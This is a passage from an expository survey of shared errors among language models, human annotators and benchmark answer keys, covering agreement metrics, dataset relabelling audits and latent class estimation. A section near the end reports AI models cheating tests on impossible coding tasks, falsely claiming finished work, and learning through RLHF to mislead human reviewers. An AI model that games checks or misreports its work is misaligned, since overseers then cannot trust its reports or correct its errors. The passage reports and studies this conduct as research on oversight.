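### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues also found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across developers and architectures. Raw agreement can't establish this, because accurate models agree more often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for accuracy:

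CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as the two being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

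Suppose two models agree on 90% of a set of four-option questions, and each puts all its probability on one option per question. If both are 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, and CAPA is 0.46. If both are 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.85, because the models must make many of the same mistakes to agree so often.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar training contributes. But CAPA's baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so an especially plausible wrong option raises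 the score of any two models that choose it, whatever their training.

This similarity also affects how models mark each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. This result is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

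Failures of separately written programs can become more or less dependent on each other as the programs improve, as Littlewood and colleagues concluded. They recalculated the benefit of a three-way vote after dropping the 15 worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, and it rose from a factor of 19 to a factor of 92. In the NASA data, voting helped least under the conditions in which single programs failed least. Even there, a majority of three failed about half as often as one program.

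Most of the models that Goel and colleagues studied are now old, but some recent ones also make closely related errors. *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark that includes classifying 483 financial passages, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra were equally accurate and that both misclassified the same 27 passages, out of 43 that at least one misclassified. Each model therefore got 35 wrong, and if their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. The paper does not establish whether the cause is training data, model behaviour or ambiguous passages.

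### Nine judges worth two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the value of a panel of models. Nine models from seven families each judged whether the first sentence in 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct. The error correlation (phi) between two models averaged 0.391 across all pairs of models, where 0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 means that both models err on exactly the same items.

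A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of votes. If each pair of k judges has error correlation φ, the average of their errors is as variable as it would be for this many independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel of nine judges, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With only the first five judges, n is already 1.95, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

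The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns was right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing to the panel's accuracy. Established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even with access to the correct answers.

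All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The models gave a unanimous label to 319 items and were right on 290 of them, so all nine gave the same wrong label to 29 items. On the other 22 of the 51, they were split between the two wrong labels. An audit that compared any two of these models would have passed all 29 shared errors.

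Kohli also tested whether difficulty explains the gap, and found that it accounts for only 6.8%, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an item that people find easy can still be very hard for language models. The result therefore fits their model if many items mislead language models but not people. The language models shared at least one tendency, which was to choose "contradiction" wrongly. This accounted for 51% of their mistakes on the 51 items, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of the full set.

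Human annotators' errors were less alike than models' errors. On three datasets, Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for models. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their votes determined the correct answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

Every figure so far depends on a set of reference answers, and a mistake there can look like an error that several models share. Liu inspected some of these cases individually. Four models from different families answered 198 graduate-level science questions, and on six of them all four gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong:

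| Question | The models' answer | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity during a titration | The right values, in a sentence | The same values, separated by a semicolon |
| Select all that apply | "1, 2, and 4" | "1, 2, 4" |
| Enthalpy of formation | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g |
| Source of an absorption line | Based on the usual link to the hydrogen line | Cold atomic interstellar medium |
| Revolutions in a particle accelerator | 2500 | 3536 |
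| Structure of a fluorinated molecule | Right compound, without its 3D arrangement | Compound with its 3D arrangement |

Liu excludes the first two as grading artefacts and attributes the other four to conventions or assumptions that the models share. But the enthalpy answer is the same quantity in different units, so whether it counts as an error depends on what the question asked for. The accelerator question is the clearest case, because independent arithmetic slips would be unlikely to all give 2500. The four-model vote was right on only 37% of the science questions, which is surprisingly low for recent models, so strict grading may have rejected other correct answers too.

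Agreement between models is much stronger evidence of a correct answer on some subjects than on others. The panel was unanimous on about 26 of the science questions, and roughly a quarter of those answers counted as wrong. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time.

Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 image questions (8.9%) on which every readable model answer was the same and contradicted the answer key, and they call these candidates for review. A separate study found a similar rate of annotation errors in the same benchmark, but models often choose the same wrong option, so their agreement doesn't show that the key is wrong. The questions need fresh human labels. An earlier version of the researchers' software had filled in model answers from the key, and fixing this increased the number of such questions elevenfold.

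Mistakes in a test's answer key can also make models' errors look more correlated as the models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, the key is wrong on 30, and two strong models each answer 2% of questions wrongly, independently of each other. On the 30 miskeyed questions, both models usually give the right answer and are marked wrong. Each model appears to make about 49 errors, 30 of them shared, and the correlation between their errors appears to be 0.59 when it is really zero. With the same key, two models that independently answer 30% of questions wrongly would show a correlation of only 0.05.

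Errors in the answer key probably explain little of Goel and colleagues' trend, because many of their models made so many real mistakes that a few wrong answers in the key would hardly matter. Such errors could explain more of the overlap between the two leading models in *FinGREAT*, which each failed on only 35 passages. In the experiment with 15 small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible errors. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* concludes that key errors were not the main source of the correlation.

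### Experts and models on the same items

Comparisons between models don't show how many errors a model shares with a human expert, and very little research measures this directly. Doing so requires three answers for each item: the model's, the expert's own, and a correct answer that depends on neither.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and 165 crowd workers classified the same texts using the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed more, with people and with one another, on the texts that divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models.

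Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model's label differs from the human one, the cause is often an ambiguous text or rule, not a mistake by the model. If people and models also tend to be wrong on the same texts, the covariance in the difficulty model is positive, and they will share more errors than they would by chance. The researchers can't count those errors because they have no correct labels, and they doubt that every text has one. The shared codebooks may also contribute to agreement. The researchers wrote them from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the 13 models, and checked them against the articles.

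Kohli's results are more encouraging for human audits of models. Most of the models' excess errors had little to do with how much the human annotators disagreed, so a human reviewer may catch many of the mistakes that models share.

The lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often experts share a model's errors. Without the model, the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of their readings. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of the 120 readings of cases that the model got wrong. They were wrong in at least 81, about four times as many. The estimate depends on only 15 cases.

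*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) points the other way. It compares the majority vote of 48 experts with the verdict of two specially trained models on 89 pitches in management research:

| | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 24 | 13 |
| Experts wrong | 32 | 20 |

Both were wrong on 20 pitches, compared with about 19 expected if their errors were unrelated. The error correlation is only 0.03. The two models had learned from institutional records, which may have taught them to look for things that the experts ignored. A model that labels from written instructions might share more of the experts' errors.

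In the same table, the majority of experts was wrong on 52 of the 89 pitches, so agreement among many experts can be a poor guide to the reference answer. But the task is to predict how research will fare, and institutional records partly reflect other experts' opinions. The cadaver study of dental X-rays used a firmer standard, tissue under a microscope. If researchers ran a model on the same X-rays, they would have the third answer for each root and could count the shared errors directly.

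## Relabelled datasets and what models learn from undetected errors

Few datasets can be checked against evidence as firm as tissue under a microscope. For most, the best evidence about hidden errors comes from people who rechecked labels that others had relied on for years. How many errors they found depended on how they chose the items and what they compared the labels with.

### Four hundred thousand scanned pages

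RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, has become the standard test for software that classifies documents by type. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice. The collection's makers never published definitions of the types, and the labels probably came from staff at the library that hosted the archive. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote the missing definitions, and seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them.

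The estimated error rate is 10.5%. Pages that fit none of the 16 types make up 5.2% of the collection, and pages that belong to a different type from the one on the label make up another 3.8%. The remaining 1.5% fit two or more types, including the one on the label, so those labels are arguably not wrong. The error rate was 1.5% for pages labelled as résumés and 31.3% for pages labelled as letters.

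Some kinds of mistake ran almost entirely one way:

| Types | Mistakes in one direction | Mistakes in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, memo | 3,253 memos labelled "letter" | 92 letters labelled "memo" |
| Questionnaire, letter | 972 letters labelled "questionnaire" | 1 questionnaire labelled "letter" |
| Invoice, budget | 1,846 budgets labelled "invoice" | 1,499 invoices labelled "budget" |
| Scientific publication, news article | 548 news articles labelled "scientific publication" | 544 scientific publications labelled "news article" |

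An unclear boundary between two categories would produce mistakes in both directions, as it does with invoices and budgets. The one-way mistakes look more like habits of the original labellers. Larson and Leach report that errors recur in the same direction in the training, validation and test sets. A model that learns such a habit in training is therefore marked correct when it repeats the error on the test set.

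A model called LayoutLLM has the best published score on the test portion, 98.8%, which means it contradicted about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The audit found 4,317 wrong labels among those 40,000, so LayoutLLM must have repeated at least 3,837 of them, or 89%. Some of these are on pages where two labels are acceptable, but most are not.

Where the archive had no scan, it holds a placeholder reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". Larson and Leach found the phrase "image not available" on 494 pages, 375 of which were labelled "advertisement". Each of the 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels learned this mistake and called all 54 placeholders in the test portion advertisements, including the 11 that had some other label.

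### How confident learning works

Reading 400,000 pages is slow, and software for finding wrong labels already exists. Confident learning is one of the best-known methods. It looks for labels that a trained model contradicts with high confidence:

1. Train a model on some of the labelled data. For items it has not seen, record the probability it gives to each category.
2. For each category, average the probability that the model gives to that category across all the items labelled with it. This average is the category's threshold.
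3. For each item, find the categories whose probabilities reach their thresholds, and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the label, count the item as a suspected error.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag the items whose labels have the least support from the model.

Suppose pages labelled "memo" receive an average probability of 0.90 for "memo". If the model gives a page labelled "letter" a 0.94 probability of being a memo, the method flags the label as a suspected error. But if the training data contained many similar memos labelled "letter", the model may instead give the page a 0.94 probability of being a letter, in which case the method accepts the wrong label.

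Confident learning thus audits labels by looking for disagreements with a model that learned from those same labels. Larson and Leach tested it with 11 models on the test portion, where their review had found 4,719 labels (11.8%) wrong or doubtful. The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% were wrong, depending on the model. The pages it flagged included only 10.5–22.8% of the bad labels.

The flags were still useful for cleaning. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had a bad label, several times the rate in a random sample. But correcting every flagged page would have left more than three-quarters of the bad labels in place.

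The thresholds were only part of the problem. Larson and Leach also tried flagging every page where a model's top choice differed from the label, however unsure the model was. That caught between 23.5% and 38.4% of the bad labels. The model's top choice matched the other 62–77%, so the model shared most of the original labellers' errors.

LayoutLMv3 had the highest test score of the 11 models, but its flags caught the smallest share of bad labels. The test score measures how closely a model's predictions match the original labels, so a model with a higher score flags fewer labels for an auditor to check.

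### What the volunteers could miss

The RVL-CDIP audit avoided this problem because people looked at every page, whether or not a model's prediction differed from its label. But the audit could still miss errors. The volunteers received pages in batches of 1,000 from a single category and decided whether each page met that category's definition, so they knew the existing label, like the reviewers who correct a model's draft. The project lead reread every page marked "no" or "unsure" but only a sample of those marked "yes", so a label that a volunteer wrongly confirmed usually stayed.

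The definitions also came partly from the labels under audit. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they sampled and only 3.8% of the invoice pages. That is a sensible way to settle an unwritten convention, but it would fail if the original labellers had put most pages of some type in the wrong category, because those labels would then count as correct. Larson and Leach did not always follow the majority. They excluded the placeholders from "advertisement" although three-quarters of the placeholders had that label.

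Comparison with an earlier study by the same group suggests that reviewers find more errors when they read more pages. The earlier study estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 16,000 training pages, leaving out pages with more than one valid label. The full review found 9.0% on the same basis, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. Some patterns, such as press releases appearing under both "news article" and "presentation", became clear only after reviewers had read many pages. Another reviewer using the same definitions might still judge some pages differently. On a test sample from five categories, agreement among the raters was 0.74 on a multi-rater version of kappa.

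### ImageNet with suggestions on the screen

The validation set of ImageNet-1k, the best-known test of image classification, has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set. About 12% of the old labels were wrong. In 1,886 photographs, nothing belonged to any of the 1,000 classes, and in another 4,150 the old label was not among the correct classes.

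While they worked, the annotators saw boxes that one model had proposed around objects and another model's 20 most likely labels, with example pictures. These suggestions helped them notice objects they might have overlooked, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have nudged people towards certain labels. A second pass, still under way, uses suggestions from stronger models. In an earlier case study on difficult images, annotators who disagreed with GPT-4o accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time when they looked again. A mistake they shared with the model would not have prompted them to look again.

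Another source of shared error was the table of class definitions that all the annotators used. It kept their labels consistent, but Volkov and colleagues point out that one wrong definition would affect the labels on every photograph containing that class.

Sometimes the annotators used evidence from outside the photograph. One image was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the animal was a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert could hardly tell from the viper. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph through a web search to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

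The new labels also allow a rough check on what models learned from the old ones. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, had been trained on ImageNet labels. It matched the old validation label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 photographs that show at least one listed object. At most 42,570 of those matches can come from photographs whose old label is still valid under the new labels. EVA-02 must therefore have repeated a wrong label on at least 1,370 or so photographs, about a third of the 4,150 whose old label was wrong. It gave a valid label on about another third, so it had learned some of the mistakes and avoided others.

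Volkov and colleagues also examined photographs to which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same label. They chose this pair because earlier work had found that the models' errors were uncorrelated. According to the new annotations, the shared label was wrong on 4.74% of the photographs that showed a listed object. This figure is too low if annotators accepted wrong suggestions that both models also favoured, and too high if annotators were wrong where the models were right.

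The team applied the same test to six other datasets that use ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet-V2, one of the six, the models' shared answer contradicted the existing label 11.15% of the time. The team attributed the excess over 4.74% to wrong labels, which gave 436 images, and called this a lower bound. But the estimate assumes that the two models share errors equally often on both datasets. This assumption is weakest for ImageNet-A, whose creators collected photographs that fool classifiers, so extra contradictions there could come from harder pictures as well as worse labels.

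### Word senses that models found suspicious

Word-sense disambiguation means choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or a financial institution. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models to pick out suspicious labels in an existing test set. Three lexicographers then reviewed the selected items independently, and a two-of-three majority decided each case. The team changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer.

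Professional lexicographers are unusually well qualified to judge these labels, although even they had only moderate agreement on hard items, with a kappa of 0.537. The main limit on the audit was that the lexicographers saw only items flagged by models, so they were unlikely to see an item if the models gave the same wrong answer as the label. An audit of RVL-CDIP that sent people only the pages on which one of its classifiers contradicted the label would have missed at least 62% of the bad labels. Large language models are less closely tied to a dataset than classifiers trained on it, so the word-sense panel probably missed a smaller share. The 267 corrections don't show how much smaller, because that would require checking some of the items the models did not flag.

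Philippov and colleagues also tested whether errors in training labels matter. They had leading language models relabel SemCor, the corpus on which most word-sense systems train, and then retrained three older systems without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Evidently, the older systems had not overcome all the bad labels in their original training data.

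Other people had labelled those test sets, so the gain cannot come only from the same model labelling both the training and test data. A new system trained on the relabelled corpus scored 90.5% on the team's own corrected test set, but the team treats that score only as confirmation because one of the models used to produce the new training labels had also helped correct the test set.

### Training and test labels from one model

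In some recent projects, a single language model supplies both the training labels and the reference labels. Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a message and chooses from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a complaint, in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They gave a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, an answer and had it write messages to fit. Qwen then chose an option for each message without seeing the intended answer, and they kept only the messages for which the two answers matched. This left 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples.

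The screening removes many errors, but Khan and Misri note that it cannot remove one that both passes share. Suppose Qwen treats complaints about a locked account as password problems when the company counts them as login problems. It will write such messages for the "password" option, then choose "password" when it reads them back. Laya will learn the same rule and score higher on the test for applying it.

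As an outside check, a model from another family labelled the test examples. It agreed with the reference labels on 96.5% of them and disagreed on 37. Khan and Misri use this result to estimate how much label error affected Laya's score. On average, Laya contradicted the reference on 140 test examples, including 15 of the 37. Khan and Misri conclude that disputed labels explain 11% of Laya's mistakes and that Laya was wrong on the other 125 examples.

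That conclusion depends on the two language models being right whenever they agree. Both could be wrong, and Laya right, on some of the 125 examples. Khan and Misri say that no person labelled any of the data, so they cannot count how many.

### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

Audits of two expert-checked benchmarks produced much higher figures, but neither figure is a rate of shared error. SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs for models to fix, with automatic tests that check whether each fix works. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, including tests that reject correct solutions. A shared error would be a faulty fix that a faulty test accepts, and most such errors would be among the problems that models appear to pass.

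FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, published a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model shares an error in the answer key only if it gives the same wrong answer, and the 42% figure doesn't measure how often that happened.

### When training rewards what reviewers miss

The errors described so far were in the data before any model was trained on it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training can also make a model's own errors harder for people to detect. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but its reasoning applies wherever models are trained on human approval.

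When reviewers rate a model's answers during training, the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those they approved. On tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, these include answers with mistakes the reviewers missed. The kinds of mistakes they catch become rarer, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch.

This could happen in a mild or a serious form. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of a model's obvious mistakes and 10% of its subtle ones:

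| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 92 | 28 |
| After training, mild form | 10 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| After training, serious form | 10 | 60 | 15 | 55 |

In the mild form, the model has improved and reviewers miss fewer mistakes than before. But reviewers also catch a smaller share, 37% instead of 77%, because the model no longer makes most of the mistakes that were easy to catch. An auditor who still assumed a 77% catch rate would see 11 mistakes and estimate a total of about 14, when there were 30. In the serious form, training has taught the model to make more subtle mistakes, and the number that reviewers miss has nearly doubled.

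The paper argues this but does not test it experimentally. As examples of current behaviour, it cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This behaviour fits the argument, but the paper also says that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so the figures don't show that reviewers have become worse at finding mistakes.

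*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested that more directly. The team trained language models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer from before and after the training. The trained models made about as many mistakes as before, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. This result matches the serious form. The models were small by current standards and the reviewers were short of time, so the effect on a careful expert auditing a newer model could be quite different.

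*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies shared weights as another risk, because copies of one model would tend to make the same hidden mistakes. No one has yet tested whether research by AI agents shares more errors than research by humans, who also learn from one another.

The paper also warns of "alien" mistakes, which people would not make and so may not look for. In its example, an agent names a test of a model's honesty `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model. Someone reviewing the agent's work could miss a mistake like this. But an expert doing the same task from scratch would probably choose another name, and comparing the two versions would expose the difference. Alien mistakes are therefore less of a threat to an audit when experts label independently than when they approve a model's drafts.

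### How models can do better than their labels

A model does not always copy the errors in its training labels, which is the strongest reply to these worries. If most labels for some kind of item are correct, the model can learn the general rule despite the wrong ones. The RVL-CDIP classifiers sometimes did this. When confident learning flagged a page for which the volunteers had found a better label, the classifier had predicted that label 67–89% of the time.

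How many labelling errors a model can tolerate depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the mislabelled items of some kind from the correctly labelled ones. With plenty of examples, its best prediction for all of them is the most common label. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the correct label stays the most common until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of options. For 16 document types, that limit is 94%. If every error assigns the same wrong type, the limit is 50%.

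Real models lose accuracy well below those limits, because they learn from a finite number of examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of Laya's training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, and random errors in 20% reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. In another run, they replaced 20% of the labels, each with the option that models most often confused with the original, and accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

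Khan and Misri estimate that the 2,818 examples with random errors were worth about 1,100 clean ones, and those with confusable errors only about 455. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team used the test set to work out which options were confusable, which may have exaggerated the gap. The direction of the gap still fits the theory, as do the results from a simpler classifier that the team was able to test at a 40% error rate. That classifier lost 19.5 points with random errors and 35.1 with confusable ones.

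About 76% of RVL-CDIP's placeholders had the label "advertisement", which is past the 50% limit, and every classifier learned to call them advertisements. Only about 12% of the correctly identified memos in the collection had the label "letter", which is well within the limit. But the limit applies to whatever groups a model can tell apart, and these may be narrower than "memo". Most of the pages carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and Larson and Leach found that a classifier given only features of the codes reached 69% accuracy. If a model can tell from the codes whose files a memo came from, and most memos in those files had the label "letter", it could learn that exception along with the general rule. Larson and Leach did not test this explanation.

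Even when a model learns to answer correctly despite errors in its training labels, someone has to recognise that it has. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes this point about training models on tasks that people can check, in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks that they can't. Developers cannot tell whether it carried over unless they can judge the harder task or understand generalisation well enough to predict the result. In the meantime, wherever the reference labels are wrong, the model is penalised for correct answers.

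The old ImageNet labels understated GPT-5.4's accuracy. On photographs that show one listed class and had the wrong old label, GPT-5.4 gave a valid answer 46% of the time, compared with 36% for EVA-02. When Volkov and colleagues scored both models against the new labels, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. EVA-02 was still well ahead overall, but the old labels had made its lead look about five points larger.

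## Estimating shared error from the labels alone

Volunteers spent about two years rereading RVL-CDIP, and few projects can repeat that effort. Since the 1970s, statisticians have tried to estimate error rates using only the labels that several labellers gave to the same items. Two labellers leave too many unknowns, as the earlier count showed, so each of these methods adds an assumption in place of ground truth. The assumption cannot be confirmed from the labels, although they sometimes contradict it.

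### Latent class models

The best-known latent class model dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene used it to rate doctors who had reviewed the same patient files. It treats the true label of each item as unobserved and gives each labeller separate error rates for each true label. In place of ground truth, it assumes conditional independence. A computer then estimates everything in rounds:

1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
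2. Compare each labeller with the provisional labels to estimate that labeller's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, with more weight for labellers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A labeller who often agrees with the others gets a low estimated error rate, and therefore more weight in the next round. That is reasonable if labellers agree because they are right.

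With two possible labels, three labellers are enough to estimate each labeller's error rates. They can produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares add up to 1, so seven shares can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: the share of items that are truly hostile, and two error rates for each labeller. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* writes out the eight equations and solves them exactly.

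The solution is easier to follow if each labeller errs equally often on hostile and harmless comments. Score a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A labeller with error rate e then has an average score of 1 − 2e. When two labellers agree, the product of their scores is +1, and when they disagree it is −1, so the average product is 1 − 2d, where d is their disagreement rate. If their errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

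1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three labellers form three pairs, which gives three such equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

For example, suppose two cheap labellers are each wrong on 20% of comments, an expert is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. The cheap labellers disagree with each other on 32% of comments and with the expert on 26%. For a cheap labeller, the right-hand side is 0.36 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, so the error rate is 20%. The same calculation, which uses no true labels, gives 10% for the expert.

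But 0.36 has a second square root, −0.6, which would mean an error rate of 80%. The full equations also have a second solution, a mirror image of the first in which every "hostile" comment is really harmless and the labellers are usually wrong. Both solutions produce the same labels, so choosing between them requires an assumption. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, picks the solution in which the labellers are more accurate in total.

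### When two of the three share errors

In the next example, the two cheap labellers share errors. Half of 10,000 comments are hostile. Each cheap labeller still has an error rate of 20%, and the expert still has an error rate of 10% and errs independently of the other two. But the cheap labellers are both wrong on 1,100 comments, compared with 400 if their errors were independent. All errors are split evenly between hostile and harmless comments.

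The cheap labellers now disagree with each other on only 18% of comments, and each still disagrees with the expert on 26%. The formula gives 0.64 for a cheap labeller, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%, and 0.36 for the expert, which corresponds to 20%. The true error rates are the reverse, 20% for a cheap labeller and 10% for the expert.

| Who gave a different label from the other two | Comments | Expert right, in truth | Expert right, as estimated |
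|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6,500 | 6,390 | 6,480 |
| The expert | 1,700 | 990 | 80 |
| One of the cheap labellers | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,440 |

The most harmful error is in the second row, where the cheap labellers outvote the expert. The latent class model estimates a 95% probability that they are right in these cases, but they are right 42% of the time. A project that used these results to correct its dataset would overrule the expert on 990 comments that the expert had labelled correctly. The model also estimates that all three labellers are wrong on 20 comments, when the true figure is 110.

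The fit is perfect, so it cannot reveal that the labellers share errors. Three independent labellers with error rates of 10%, 10% and 20% would match the number of comments in every row. Egami and Shin (2026) show in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that, in general, fitting the model to three labellers uses all seven free shares, leaving none to test the assumption of independence.

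A fourth labeller makes it possible to test whether the labellers err independently. With J labellers and two labels, there are 2^J − 2J − 2 spare shares, so four labellers leave six. Suppose a second expert joins, who is also wrong on 10% of comments and errs independently of everyone. The formula can now be applied to any three of the four. It estimates a cheap labeller's error rate at 20% when the trio includes both experts, but at 10% when it includes both cheap labellers. If all four erred independently, these estimates would differ only through sampling error, so some of the four must share errors.

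The contradiction does not show which labellers share errors. The same counts would arise if the cheap labellers were independent and wrong on 10% of comments, while the two experts were each wrong on 20% and shared 1,100 errors. An auditor who trusts the experts will conclude that the cheap labellers share errors, but the labels fit both explanations equally well.

### Two labellers in two populations

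Some projects have only two labellers. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests can be enough to estimate the tests' error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates. Two tests give four possible combinations of results. The shares of these combinations sum to one, so each population contributes three free shares. The six shares from both populations match the number of unknowns, which are two disease rates and four error rates.

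There are enough equations to solve for the unknowns only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the tests err independently within each. For comments, the populations might be a quiet hobby forum and a political one. Hostility on the hobby forum may be subtler and harder to recognise, in which case the error rates differ and the estimates will be wrong.

The second population doesn't help with shared errors. In the extreme case, two labellers make identical mistakes, so they never disagree in either population. The method then estimates every error rate as zero, however often both are wrong.

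### Alarms from the algebra

In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to test the independence assumption from the labels alone. Any true share of a finite dataset is a ratio of whole numbers. The solution for three independent labellers contains a square root, which must also come out as a ratio of whole numbers if the errors are exactly independent in the sample. An irrational result therefore shows that they were not.

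In the example with one expert, suppose the cheap labellers had shared 1,200 errors instead of 1,100. They would disagree on 16% of comments, and the formula would estimate their error rate as (1 − √0.68)/2, or about 8.77%. This estimate is irrational, but a true error rate must be a whole number of comments divided by 10,000, so the alarm sounds. With 1,100 shared errors, the root is √0.64, or exactly 0.8, so the alarm does not sound even though the estimates are badly wrong.

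So an alarm proves that the labellers' errors are dependent, but they can also be dependent when no alarm sounds, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges. Real labellers nearly always have some correlation in their errors, so the alarm will sound for almost any real dataset, including those where the correlation is too small to matter. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues say this limits its use. The method can also fail more obviously, by giving a solution that falls outside the range from 0 to 100% or contains the square root of a negative number, and these failures are probably more informative. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* uses them to discard trios that are too correlated, on the hypothesis that worse failures indicate stronger correlation, but reports that small correlations remain hard to handle. When error rates are close to certain values, even a slight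 correlation can make the estimate very inaccurate.

In majority voting, an auditor treats the majority label as the truth. The resulting error rates are always possible values, however wrong they are, so the auditor gets no warning from them.

When labellers are close to independent, the method can estimate shared errors well. Corrada-Emmanuel trained classifiers to predict from census records whether a person had a job. Each learned from different records and features, and their errors had a correlation of only about 0.02. Three of them labelled 20,000 records and agreed unanimously on 8,776. The algebraic method estimated that 257 of those labels were wrong, and the true number was 279. Majority voting would estimate zero, because it treats every unanimous label as correct.

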